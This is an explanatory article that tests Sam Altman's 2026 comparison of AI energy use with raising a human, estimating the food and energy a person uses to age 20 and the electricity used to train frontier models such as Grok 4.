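# The energy arithmetic behind Sam Altman's comparison of training AI with raising a human

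## What Altman said, and the units needed to test it

Training an AI model, the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, takes a great deal of electricity, and the trained model uses a little more each time it answers a question. People get their energy from food and spend years learning before they can answer much. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, compared the two in an interview in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. He said that it also takes a lot of energy to "train a human", and that AI has probably caught up with people in energy efficiency.

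The remark angered many people, most of whom disliked hearing a childhood described as energy use. A columnist in The Irish Times (2026) found the argument itself "fairly banal" but the framing troubling. Whether the comparison is true is a separate question, which we can largely answer with numbers once it is clear what Altman claimed. Much of the coverage reported a different claim from the one he seems to have made.

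### The exchange in New Delhi

Altman was in the city for the India AI Impact Summit, and that Friday the daily newspaper The Indian Express hosted him at one of its Express Adda sessions. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* identifies the interviewer as Anant Goenka, executive director of the Indian Express Group. Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons ‘unfair’ bleats Sam Altman* describes dozens of rapid-fire questions in an hour, a format that did not favour careful answers.

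Altman first addressed water, dismissing as "completely untrue" the claim, common on social media, that each ChatGPT query uses 17 gallons of it. He considered concern about electricity fair when it was about "the energy consumption, not per query, but in total", since the world now uses so much AI, and he concluded that "we need to move towards nuclear or wind and solar very quickly" (Business Today, 2026). Goenka also cited Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, on the electricity used by a single query. TechRound reports the figure as 1.5 iPhone battery charges, while Business Today reports one charge, down from an earlier estimate of ten. Altman replied that the true amount was nowhere near that.

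He then said it is "always unfair" that people compare "how much energy it takes to train an AI model" with "how much it costs a human to do one inference query". (Inference is the industry's word for a trained model producing an answer, which Altman applied here to a person.) He said a human also needs training, which takes some 20 years of living and all the food eaten in that time "before you get smart". He added that each human also depends on "the very widespread evolution of the hundred billion people that have ever lived", who had to learn how to escape predators and "figure out science and whatever" before they could produce anyone now alive.

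Altman then made what he called "the fair comparison", between the energy ChatGPT needs to answer a question "once its model is trained" and the energy a human needs to answer the same one. He said that "probably AI has already caught up on an energy efficiency basis", and added "measured that way", a phrase that caused much of the later confusion.

### The argument in steps

Spoken answers leave things out. With the missing step supplied, Altman's runs roughly as follows:

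1. Critics compare the energy of training a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question.
2. A person who can answer the question has a training cost too.
3. A fair comparison has to treat training the same way on both sides.
4. Leaving training out on both sides does this. What remains is the energy a trained model uses for an answer and the energy an educated adult uses for the same answer.
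5. On that measure AI has probably caught up with people.

Altman never states the third step, but his complaint makes no sense without it, and the step is hard to dispute. Even Johar, whose essay *The Future of Being Human, Quietly Being Defined?* is largely hostile to the remark, accepts that the critics' comparison mixes what it takes to form a capability with what it takes to use it, and that Altman's correction can be coherent as accounting.

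The critics, as Altman describes them, compare the energy used to train an AI with the energy a person uses to answer one question. He proposes comparing the energy each uses per answer instead. His comparison leaves out training energy for both, including the 20 years of food, so his conclusion would be no stronger or weaker if he had said five years or fifty. The hundred billion ancestors don't affect it either, and their energy use is a separate calculation. He uses the 20 years only to support the second step, by reminding the audience that people aren't born ready to answer questions.

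The argument therefore depends empirically on the fifth step alone. Altman gave no figure in that step for either the model or the person, so his "probably" is fair.

There is also a gap at the fourth step. Leaving training out on both sides is one consistent way to compare, but putting it in on both sides is another. Johar names the pair "trained-to-trained" and "full-stack-to-full-stack". In a full-stack comparison each answer carries a share of the training that made it possible. Training is a fixed cost, which someone pays once however many answers follow, whereas the energy of an answer is a marginal cost, which each further answer adds. Dividing the fixed cost among all the answers is what accountants call amortisation. If N is the number of answers that a model or a person gives over a working life, the quantities to compare become:

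- for the model, T(AI) ÷ N(AI) + A(AI)
- for the person, T(person) ÷ N(person) + A(person)

Here the 20 years matter a great deal, and so does the number of answers, which is far larger for a popular chatbot than for any person. Altman gave a reason to reject the critics' lopsided comparison, but no reason to prefer his alternative to the full-stack one. In principle, one of these could favour AI and the other humans.

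The first step is also questionable. Some people do argue the way he describes, but a critic worried about the load on power grids need not compare AI with a human at all. TechRadar's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT water use claims are 'completely untrue'* argues that the issue is the new demand from billions of daily queries. Altman had just granted that concern about total energy use was fair, and he doesn't withdraw that concession in any of the five steps.

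### Two readings of the remark

The claim above is about energy per answer after training, referred to here as the per-answer reading. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported it that way in Fortune (*Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*, 2026), and so did TechRound.

Many readers met a different claim, the upbringing reading: raising a person takes more energy than training a model, so AI is more efficient once the person's upbringing is counted. In the notation above, this means that T(person) is greater than T(AI). The summary at the top of the Outlook Business article describes Altman as arguing that AI training is energy-efficient "compared to the 20-year human learning cycle", although the article itself reports the per-answer comparison. TweakTown's *OpenAI boss says AI is energy efficient because humans take '20 years'* gives the upbringing in its title as the reason for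 AI's efficiency. The 20-year figure, which the per-answer reading doesn't use, is needed here to calculate T(person).

Editing explains part of the divergence. On 21 February an account on X called Chief Nerd posted a clip of the answer with a caption, which TechSpot reproduces, that replaces the words about a human doing one inference query with an ellipsis. The cut removes the complaint about mixing training with answering and leaves a comparison between training a model and training a human. The quotation in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East omits the same words without an ellipsis. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman* quotes the 20 years and the hundred billion people but omits the fair comparison. Landymore, in *Sam Altman Fumes That It Takes Longer to Train a Human*, also omits it and goes straight from the ancestors to "measured that way", so the phrase seems to mean "counting all of human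 evolution". Tom's Hardware interprets the phrase the same way.

Altman's wording also invites the listener to compare training a model with raising a child, because he used the verb "train" for both. His conclusion ignores the energy in 20 years of meals, but those meals are the most vivid part of his answer, so an audience will naturally assume that his argument depends on them.

Altman's fair comparison is also ambiguous. He specified that the model should already be trained, but said only "versus a human", without adding that the human should be trained already. He could therefore be read as comparing a single ChatGPT answer with a person's whole life so far. The Mainstream's *Sam Altman defends AI energy use, compares ChatGPT efficiency to humans* reports him as proposing this, and TweakTown, reading him the same way, finds it hypocritical. It would be hypocritical, because it counts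 the human's training but not the model's, which is the reverse of the mistake he was complaining about. That is a good reason to doubt that he meant it.

The per-answer reading clearly fits Altman's full wording better, because the sentence directly before "measured that way" is about a model that has finished training. The upbringing reading is still worth testing, because much of the public heard it that way and because it is a definite claim about two quantities that can both be estimated.

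### Power, energy and food

Energy is an amount, and power is the rate at which something uses it. The watt (W) is a unit of power, and the watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. A 10 W light bulb uses 10 Wh in an hour, and a 100 W appliance uses the same amount in six minutes. Altman said in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, which he said is about what an oven uses in just over a second (quoted in Willison, 2025).

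Energy units increase by a factor of a thousand at each step from the watt-hour to the kilowatt-hour (kWh), megawatt-hour (MWh), gigawatt-hour (GWh) and terawatt-hour (TWh). Household electricity bills are in kilowatt-hours. Terawatt-hours are used for whole industries. TechSpot puts the consumption of the world's data centres, which house the computers behind AI and most other online services, at around 415 TWh a year.

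Food packets state energy in kilocalories (kcal), which everyday speech shortens to "calories". Both units measure the same thing, so the conversion is a matter of multiplication. One kilocalorie is about 4,187 joules, the joule being the standard scientific unit of energy, and one watt-hour is 3,600 joules. Dividing the one by the other gives 1.163 Wh to the kilocalorie. For a person who eats 2,000 kcal in a day:

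2,000 kcal × 1.163 Wh per kcal = 2,326 Wh, or about 2.3 kWh

Averaged over 24 hours, this comes to 97 W, or about 100 W. An adult's whole body uses about as much power as an old incandescent light bulb.

| Amount of energy | Equivalent in food, at 2,000 kcal per person per day |
|---|---|
| 1 Wh | one person for 37 seconds |
| 1 kWh | one person for about 10 hours |
| 1 MWh | one person for about 14 months |
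| 1 GWh | about 1,200 people for a year |
| 1 TWh | about 1.2 million people for a year |

Food energy and electricity can both be measured in kilowatt-hours, but they are not interchangeable. Food energy is the chemical energy in what a person eats. Electricity has to be generated, and power stations lose energy in the process. A gas-fired station that turns 40 per cent of its fuel into electricity burns 2.5 kWh of gas for every 1 kWh it sends out. Energy in its raw form, before such losses, is called primary energy. Producing food also takes energy, for fertiliser, tractors, lorries and refrigerators. A comparison of food eaten with electricity used therefore measures energy at different stages of the two supply chains. The comparison may still be useful, but anyone who quotes it ought to mention this mismatch.

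### What to count, and per what

Training energy is the electricity used to produce a model. Large numbers of specialised chips process huge amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its output is good. Developers carry out many experiments and failed runs before the final training run, which produces the released model. An estimate of training energy may or may not include this earlier work. Inference energy is the electricity the finished model uses to produce answers.

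The division is less clear for people. A doctor keeps learning at work, and her body draws its 100 W whether she is answering a question, waiting for one or asleep. Altman's argument makes the reasonable simplification of treating the energy used in upbringing as separate, so that it can be set aside.

Any figure for energy per answer also depends on the unit of work being compared. Altman's unit was "a question", but some questions take a person two seconds and others take a week. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that a model's energy use also changes with the complexity of the query, and that making an image is a different job from answering in text. The unit could be one answer, one page of writing or one completed programming task, provided that the person and the model do the same job to a similar standard.

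The last choice is the boundary, meaning which energy uses to count. If a person takes six minutes (a tenth of an hour) to write a reply, their whole body, at 100 W, uses 10 Wh. Counting only the brain, which runs at about 20 W, gives 2 Wh, while counting the whole body and a 30 W laptop gives 13 Wh. The figure for an AI answer also depends on the boundary, which can include only the chips that computed it or also the cooling and the machines that stand idle between requests.

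## The energy used in raising a person to age 20

Altman's 20 years of food is the easiest part of his remark to turn into a number. At 2,000 kcal a day:

2,000 kcal × 365 days × 20 years = 14.6 million kcal

14.6 million kcal × 1.163 Wh per kcal = 17.0 MWh

The flat rate of 2,000 kcal a day is wrong for almost any single year, because a baby eats far less than that and a teenage boy eats far more. Whether these errors cancel out over the 20 years depends on how much energy children need at each age.

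### Checking the 17 MWh

The usual reference for the energy a person uses while growing up is *Human energy requirements* (2004), the report of an expert group convened by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) with the World Health Organization and the United Nations University. The group relied heavily on studies using doubly labelled water, which contains rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. Researchers measure how quickly these leave the body to work out how much carbon dioxide a person produces, and therefore how much energy they use in ordinary life.

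For ages 1 to 18, FAO drew on measurements of 801 boys and 808 girls and fitted an equation to body weight. For a boy weighing w kilograms, daily energy use in kcal is:

310.2 + 63.3w − 0.263w²

The group then added 2 kcal for each gram a child gains in a day. By this method, a nine-year-old boy weighing 29.7 kg uses 1,959 kcal a day and needs another 19 kcal for growth. According to FAO, growth takes about 35 per cent of a baby's energy in the first three months but under 2 per cent from the second year onwards, so nearly all the food a person eats while growing up goes on running the body.

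In FAO's *Calculation of energy requirements*, adults' energy needs also depend on how active they are. From age 18 to 20, the totals below assume a moderately active 70 kg man, who needs 3,050 kcal a day, and a moderately active 55 kg woman, who needs 2,300 kcal a day.

| Age | Boys (thousand kcal) | Girls (thousand kcal) |
|---|---|---|
| Birth to 1 | 237 | 219 |
| 1 to 18 | 13,117 | 11,289 |
| 18 to 20 | 2,227 | 1,679 |
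| Total | 15,581 | 13,187 |
| Total in MWh | 18.1 | 15.3 |
| Difference from 17 MWh | 7% more | 10% less |

The average for the two sexes is 16.7 MWh, less than 2 per cent below the flat-rate figure. The match is partly luck, because the flat rate is too high for young children and too low for teenagers. Neither boys nor girls need 2,000 kcal a day until they are about ten, and more than half the food they eat by age 20 is eaten after age 12. A one-year-old boy uses about 46 W and a 17-year-old boy 165 W.

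Activity affects energy needs about as much as sex does. From the age of six, FAO recommends lowering the estimated requirement by 15 per cent for children who are less active than average and raising it by 15 per cent for those who are more active. Applied up to age 18, this gives a range from about 14 MWh for inactive girls to 20 MWh for very active boys. These figures are for healthy, well-nourished groups and exclude overeating and food that people buy and throw away. Still, 17 MWh is a reasonable round figure for the energy a person's body uses by the age of 20.

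Anthropologists have made similar calculations for hunter-gatherer societies. *Energetic demand of multiple dependents and the evolution of slow human growth* (Gurven and Walker, 2005) estimates the food a child needs from conception to age 18. Among the Ache of Paraguay, a girl needs 11.2 million kcal and a boy 11.9 million, or 13 to 14 MWh. Among the Ju/'hoansi of Botswana and Namibia, who grow more slowly, the estimates are 8.0 and 9.4 million kcal (9 to 11 MWh). The FAO tables give 11.5 million kcal for a girl and 13.4 million for a boy up to the same age.

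The Ache figures are close to FAO's, but they are not an independent check, because Gurven and Walker multiplied body weights by energy needs per kilogram from a 1985 report by the same three UN bodies. Their finding that slow growth saves food is more useful here. An Ache boy who put on weight early, as a chimpanzee does, would need 25 per cent more food by the age of 18, so a long childhood takes less food than its length suggests.

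### The brain alone

Someone might object that most of this food has nothing to do with becoming clever. Legs and a liver don't answer questions. Counting only the brain, at 20 W:

20 W × 24 hours × 365 days × 20 years = 3.5 MWh

This is about a fifth of the whole-body figure, which agrees with the usual estimate for adults. *The restless brain*, by the neuroscientist Marcus Raichle, reports that the brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses 20 per cent of its energy.

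Children's brains use a much larger share of the body's energy. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, combined brain scans to calculate the brain's use of glucose, its main fuel, from birth to adulthood. This equalled 50 to 60 per cent of the body's resting energy use in newborns and peaked in childhood at about 66 per cent, or 43 per cent of a child's total daily energy needs. Older estimates, repeated in *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, put the peak at birth, at 87 per cent of resting use, falling to 44 per cent by the age of five.

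A five-year-old boy needs about 1,470 kcal a day, or 71 W, and his brain uses 43 per cent of that, or roughly 30 W. A flat 20 W is therefore too low at this age, and it may be slightly too high later. *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?* (Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues, 2022) describes the peak as twice the adult rate, which would put an adult brain nearer 15 W. It also estimates the peak from blood flow to the brain in a separate sample, at 143 g of glucose a day, compared with Kuzawa's 146 g for girls and 167 g for boys. A brain that ran at 30 W for all 20 years would use 5.3 MWh, so even a large correction to the 20 W figure would leave the brain's total well below the body's.

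More fundamentally, the brain-only figure leaves out the energy used by the heart, lungs and gut, which the brain needs to work. It is like estimating AI's energy use by counting the chips but not the cooling.

The brain's demands may also affect how long the rest of the body has to be fed. The brain's energy use peaks at around age four or five, when children put on weight most slowly. Northwestern University's *A long childhood feeds the hungry human brain* (2014) presents this as support for an old idea in anthropology that children grow slowly because the brain takes energy that would otherwise go into growth. Kaplan, Hill and colleagues argue in *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution* that childhood became so long because people had to learn difficult ways of getting food. If either explanation is right, part of the energy used by the rest of a child's body is an indirect result of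 having a brain that learns.

### Why the energy of learning is hard to isolate

It would be neater still to count only the energy used for learning, and leave out the energy used to stay alive. The obvious way to do this is to measure how much more energy the brain uses when it is working hard. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, estimates that goal-directed thinking uses only 5 per cent more energy than the resting brain, or 1 W more for a 20 W brain.

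Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka (2025), in *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap*, conclude that a mental task typically raises the brain's energy use by no more than 5 per cent, which raises the whole body's by about 1 per cent. They found only a few studies that covered the whole brain, with results ranging from no significant change to an increase of about 10 per cent. The totals are small partly because some regions become less active during a task while others work harder. In a laboratory test, professional chess players did not use significantly more energy during a match than when sitting at rest, although popular articles claim that players burn 6,000 kcal a day at tournaments.

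Suppose, generously, that a child concentrated hard for eight hours a day, every day from birth to the age of 20:

1 W × 8 hours × 365 days × 20 years = 58 kWh

The extra energy used in doing tasks rather than resting is 0.06 MWh, or 25 days' food. This isn't really the energy of learning, because a good deal of learning may happen during what researchers count as rest, but it could be used to make human education seem to take remarkably little energy.

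Jamadar and colleagues say the brain uses glucose to consolidate memories, as well as for repair and basic upkeep. People lying idle in a scanner also remember things and make plans. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) quotes the neuroscientist Jordan Theriault, who suspects that the brain uses most of its background energy to predict what will happen next. A brain can only predict well if it has learned from past events. Nobody yet knows exactly how the brain divides its background energy among these jobs.

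This division is harder to make for children. A young brain forms many more connections between its cells than it will keep, and experience helps determine which ones survive. Aronoff and colleagues link the childhood peak in energy use to this process. Some of the process is clearly learning, but some is growth that would happen whatever the child was taught. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka write that acquiring a new skill seems to take more energy than using a familiar one, though the difference can disappear with practice. A figure taken from adults doing routine tasks could therefore be too low for a child, who is learning many skills for the first time.

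Isolating the energy used for learning would require comparing an ordinary child with one who grew up healthy without learning anything, which is impossible. Estimates can therefore range from a small fraction of a megawatt-hour to most of the energy the brain uses, and on Kaplan and colleagues' view of childhood, one could argue for the full 17 MWh used by the whole body. Scientists can at least measure the whole-body figure.

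### The fuel behind the food

Every figure so far is food energy, which leaves out the fuel it takes to grow, process, transport and cook the food. Estimates for the United States commonly put this at seven to ten units of primary energy for each unit of food energy that people eat. For 17 MWh of food:

17 MWh × 7 = 119 MWh

17 MWh × 10 = 170 MWh

The ratio depends heavily on diet, waste and which stages an estimate covers, so the result is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Grain-fed beef takes much more fuel per calorie than bread. A family that grows its own food by hand might use almost no fuel except for cooking. But for an American child, it is safe to say that the fuel used to supply the meals contains many times the energy in the food.

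An upbringing also involves a heated home, clothes, journeys, hospitals and roads. The simplest way to include all of these is to take a country's entire energy use and divide it by its population. The United States uses about 94 quadrillion BTU of primary energy a year. (The BTU, or British thermal unit, is the unit American energy statistics use, and equals 0.293 Wh.) With 340 million people:

94 quadrillion BTU × 0.293 Wh per BTU = about 27,500 TWh

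27,500 TWh ÷ 340 million people = 81 MWh per person per year

81 MWh × 20 years = 1,620 MWh, or about 1.6 GWh

This is roughly 95 times the food figure. An average American's share of the country's energy use is about 9 kW of continuous power, compared with the 100 W the body needs. The total already includes the fuel used for food, so adding the 119 to 170 MWh would count that fuel twice.

The 1.6 GWh figure is a loose measure of the energy needed to raise a person, and it reflects a standard of living more than the requirements of a human mind. The average covers people of all ages, so it includes the energy adults use to commute and run factories. It also includes exports that other countries use, but leaves out the energy used to make imports. Some of the electricity it counts is used by American data centres, including for training AI. Most people in the world grow up on much less energy.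 In India, where Altman was speaking, energy use per person is a small fraction of the American level, yet children grow into adults who can answer questions just as well.

### Parents, teachers and double counting

Besides 17 MWh of food, a child needs years of work from parents and teachers to become a competent adult, and the adults' bodies use energy while they do that work. Kaplan and colleagues found that by the age of 15, children in the foraging societies they studied had eaten over a quarter of the food they would eat in their lives, but had obtained less than 5 per cent of the food they would ever obtain. Adults supplied nearly all the food that the children ate but did not obtain themselves.

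The energy that adults add to the total depends on how much of their time counts as raising the child. A parent who spends four hours a day with a child for 20 years uses 2.9 MWh in those hours, at 100 W. A teacher's 100 W, shared among 25 pupils, comes to 4 W each, or 52 kWh over 13 years of school at 1,000 hours a year. Together these raise the total from 17 MWh to about 20 MWh. Counting everything two parents ate over the 20 years would raise it to 51 MWh, but that food also supported the parents' work and perhaps the upbringing of other children.

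It is easy to count the same energy twice here. The FAO figures for babies already include the energy in breast milk, so adding the extra food a mother eats to make the milk counts most of that food's energy twice. Heating school buildings is a larger example. It belongs in a full account of an upbringing and can be added to the 17 MWh, but not to the 1.6 GWh, which already includes it, along with the fuel for the school bus and for the teacher's drive to work.

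Gurven and Walker define the burden on parents as what their children eat minus what the children produce, so the burden is already included in the children's food and shouldn't be added to it. For Ache families, the food that children found for themselves reduced the burden by 19 per cent, which changes who provides the food but not how much a child eats.

Including parents' food in both their own energy accounts and their children's would also count it twice, so the accounts of everyone in the country would add up to more energy than the country used. Dividing national energy use by population avoids this because the shares must add up to the total, but it gives each person an equal share, whatever they used the energy for.

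If the question is how much energy society uses to produce a capable adult, the comparison should include the energy used by parents and teachers. To be fair, it would then also have to include the energy used by the engineers who build an AI model, including for their offices and food. It would also need a rule for where to stop, because the parents had parents too, and counting each earlier generation leads back to Altman's hundred billion ancestors.

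Altman spoke of the food a person eats in 20 years, so the whole-body figure is closest to what he said. The table lists it with the alternatives. The first four rows show food energy and the last two show primary energy.

| What is counted | Energy over 20 years | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Extra brain energy for eight hours of hard thinking a day | 0.06 MWh | How much more energy does a person use by concentrating instead of resting? |
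| The brain, at 20 W | 3.5 MWh | How much energy does the organ that does the learning use? |
| The whole body | 17 MWh (girls 15.3, boys 18.1) | How much food does a person need to reach the age of 20? |
| The whole body, plus a parent and teachers during the hours they spend on the child | about 20 MWh | How much food energy do the child and the adults teaching and caring for the child use? |
| Fuel to grow, process, transport and cook the food, at US ratios | about 120 to 170 MWh | How much fuel does it take to feed a person until the age of 20? |
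| All energy use per person in the United States | about 1,600 MWh (1.6 GWh) | How much energy does a rich, energy-hungry country use per person in 20 years? |

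## The electricity used in training a frontier model

In the upbringing reading of Altman's remark, raising one person takes more energy than training one model. A person's first 20 years take 17 MWh of food, or about 1.6 GWh if we count an American's share of all national energy use. To check the claim, we also need the training energy of a frontier model, the industry's name for the largest and most capable models of their time. Developers rarely publish this figure. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the research, notes that they have not disclosed the energy use of several recent frontier models, or the full amount of computation used to train them.

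Outsiders therefore have to estimate a model's training electricity from the hardware. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, did this for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, and got 310 GWh.

### Rebuilding the Grok 4 estimate

xAI trained Grok 4 on H100s, which are graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips that do most of the work in AI. Nvidia makes them. An H100-hour is one of these chips working for one hour, and Epoch's calculation starts from the number of H100-hours and multiplies.

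| Step | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at maximum power | 246 million hours × 700 W | 172 GWh |
| Other hardware in the data centre | × 2.03 | 350 GWh |
| Cooling and power conversion | × 1.2 | 420 GWh |
| Average power as a share of the peak | × 0.75 | 315 GWh |

The product is slightly above Epoch's 310 GWh, presumably because the published factors are rounded.

The 246 million hours are the least certain input. Epoch estimated them from what it knew about the training of Grok 3, the previous model, and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up for Grok 4. It calls xAI's public statements "often vague" and says the result has "significant uncertainty". The energy estimate is proportional to the hours, so half as many hours would mean half the energy.

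The total of 246 million chip-hours is at least feasible. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, with analysis by Epoch, puts at least 100,000 H100s at Colossus, the Memphis data centre where xAI trained Grok 4. xAI later doubled the site to 200,000 chips, and EPRI could not tell how many were running during the training. The run would take 103 days on 100,000 chips or 51 days on 200,000. Neither would be unusual, since frontier training runs now exceed 100 days.

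The 700 W figure is the specified maximum power of one version of the H100. The only guess in it is Epoch's assumption that xAI used that version.

The factor of 2.03 covers the equipment around the chips, such as ordinary processors and network switches, which uses about one watt for every watt used by the GPUs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses a similar ratio, with 1,453 W of computing equipment for each H100, 2.08 times the chip's own 700 W. Both figures come from Epoch AI, so their agreement is only a check on consistency.

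The next factor is power usage effectiveness, the electricity entering a data centre divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. Epoch assumes a ratio of 1.2 for Colossus. In its 2026 documentation, Epoch allows the ratio to vary from 1.1 to 1.7 when it is unsure what a developer's power figures include. A ratio of 1.1 would put Grok 4 at about 290 GWh, and 1.7 would put it at about 450 GWh. Together, the factors of 2.03 and 1.2 imply that GPUs receive 41 per cent of the site's electricity. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* found about 40 per cent across AI data centres.

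Finally, chips seldom run at maximum power for months on end. Epoch cites power measurements that put the average at three quarters of the peak. *Position* (2026), which argues for tracking the footprint of open-source AI, gives a typical range of 60 to 80 per cent for GPUs. Applied to the whole site, that range would give 250 to 340 GWh.

EPRI puts Colossus's peak capacity at around 150 MW when the site had 100,000 chips. That is 1,500 W per chip with everything included, compared with about 1,700 W from Epoch's factors. Using EPRI's figure with the same hours and the same three-quarters factor gives about 280 GWh. The hardware factors are therefore probably right to within a third or so, and most of the uncertainty is in the number of hours.

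### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

Training GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model from which the first ChatGPT descended, is usually estimated to have used about 1.3 GWh. Training Grok 4 took roughly 240 times as much, though people still quote the GPT-3 figure as if it described AI today.

Epoch AI also publishes estimates of the power that models needed during training, which are available for many more models than energy figures are:

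| Model | Developer | Released | Power for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 4.8 MW |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 19 MW |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 22 MW |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 110 MW |

The power used to train frontier models almost doubled each year between GPT-3 and Grok 3. EPRI puts GPT-4's power slightly higher, at 22 MW, and finds that power for the largest models grew by a factor of 2.2 a year from 2018 to 2025.

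Power is a poor guide to energy use, though, because it doesn't account for how long the training lasted. PaLM, a 2022 Google model, needed eight times as much computation as GPT-3, yet Epoch puts its training power at 2 MW, less than half of GPT-3's. A developer can reduce the power needed by using fewer chips for longer, or by using more efficient ones.

EPRI estimates that the duration of training runs has recently grown by 25 to 50 per cent a year. With power growing 2.2 times a year, the energy used grows 2.8 to 3.3 times a year. The increase from 1.3 GWh to 310 GWh in just over five years is equivalent to growth of 2.9 times a year, which is within that range.

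Estimating from computation gives much the same answer. EPRI finds that the computation used for training has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, while the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40 per cent a year, according to Epoch AI. Better chips have therefore slowed the growth in training energy to a factor of about 3 a year (4.2 divided by 1.4). "Doubling every year" accurately describes the growth in power but understates the growth in energy.

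### Models released in 2026

Grok 4 is now well over a year old, and there seems to be no published estimate of the energy used to train any of the leading models of 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* charts the record for training power using Epoch's data up to August 2026, when the record stood at just over 100 MW.

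These records include only models whose developers have released enough information for an estimate, so they don't show that growth has stopped. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the computation used to train frontier language models is growing fivefold each year.

A range for 2026 can be derived from computation and chip efficiency. Suppose that a leading model needed at least as much computation as Grok 4 and at most five times as much, which allows for one further year of growth at Epoch's rate. Suppose also that its developer used Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. In Epoch's documentation, a GB200 and the computing equipment around it need 2,090 W and do the work of 2.53 H100s:

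2,090 W ÷ 2.53 = 826 W for the work of one H100

826 W ÷ 1,453 W = 0.57

The newer chips therefore need 57 per cent of the energy for the same computation, if everything else about the training stays the same:

310 GWh × 0.57 = about 180 GWh for the same computation as Grok 4

180 GWh × 5 = about 900 GWh for five times the computation

This range of 180 to 900 GWh is derived and can't replace a disclosed figure. The upper half seems more likely. EPRI expects training runs to lengthen more slowly from now on, by 10 to 20 per cent a year. Even so, one more year of the power trend would raise Grok 4's 310 GWh to between 750 and 820 GWh.

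The size of the largest sites sets a rough ceiling. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, stated in a filing quoted by Willison (2026) that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, its newer data centre. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the site had at least 830 MW of GPU servers in June. If all of them had worked on one model for 100 days, with the same allowances for cooling and average power as before:

830 MW × 2,400 hours × 1.2 × 0.75 = about 1,800 GWh, or 1.8 TWh

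The real figure for Grok 5 is probably well below this, because Anthropic, a rival developer, pays to use part of the capacity at the two Colossus sites, according to the same filing.

### Experiments, failed runs and making the chips

All of these figures leave out the work before the final training run, including models that developers train but never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much this work adds at MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, disclosed their spending on computing for research and development when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the computation used to train the models each company released, converted it to dollars at market prices for chip time, and divided it by the disclosed spending. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate for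 2024.

Final runs came to 9.6 per cent of the spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. If energy followed spending, and xAI resembled these companies, the work leading to Grok 4 would have used:

310 GWh ÷ 0.226 = about 1,400 GWh at MiniMax's share

310 GWh ÷ 0.096 = about 3,200 GWh at OpenAI's share

The 3,200 GWh is hard to believe. Even at full power for a year, Colossus would use only about 2,600 GWh at its doubled size of 300 MW, which EPRI expected it to reach in autumn 2025. Energy use also isn't exactly proportional to spending. Denain and Wu note that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because of waits between jobs, failures and debugging. A rented chip costs the same when idle but uses less electricity. The three shares are also estimates with wide margins of error, and MiniMax's falls to about 12 per cent without its video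 models.

A different Epoch estimate, in the summary of its work with EPRI, divides AI's power demand in 2025 roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. On that split, including experiments would only double the training figure, to about 620 GWh for Grok 4. The categories may not match those of Denain and Wu, since "training" could include large models that were never released. For Grok 4, multiplying the training figure by two to five seems defensible, but ten seems too high.

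Some smaller projects have published energy figures for more than their final runs. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of openly published models from Switzerland, estimates that the main training runs the team logged used 1.1 GWh, out of about 5 GWh for the whole project. That is 22 per cent, but the true share is higher because the log misses some stages of the final training. The share was much larger for Noor, an Arabic language model. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* puts the main training of four models at 41.6 MWh and the research before it at 10.7 MWh, so final training took 80 per cent of the two combined. There seems to be no fixed ratio, and the energy a team uses on research depends on how much it has to discover for itself.

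It isn't obvious how much of the energy used in this research to attribute to one model. Experiments for Grok 4 may also have taught xAI things that it used for Grok 5, in which case attributing all their energy to both models would count it twice. The same problem arises when counting the energy used by parents and teachers toward raising one human.

Epoch's 310 GWh also leaves out the energy used to make the chips. A chip lasts for years and works on many models, so only part of its manufacturing energy counts towards Grok 4. The 246 million hours amount to about 28,000 years of one chip's work. Assuming each chip works for four years, Grok 4 used up the equivalent of 7,000 chips. Making each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment would have to take 4.4 MWh to add 10 per cent to the 310 GWh. That is about a quarter of the energy in the food a person eats by the age of 20. A larger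 manufacturing figure would raise the model's side of the comparison further.

### One model measured in people

Dividing Epoch's estimate by the food figure gives the number of people who could grow up on the same amount of energy:

310 GWh ÷ 17 MWh = about 18,000 people

Counting only the brain, at 3.5 MWh, raises this to almost 90,000. Using an American's share of all national energy use lowers it a great deal:

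310 GWh ÷ 1,620 MWh = about 190 people

*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), published by Epoch, makes an equivalent comparison. It equates the energy used in the final training of Grok 4 with what a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. The same energy would last 200 Americans 20 years.

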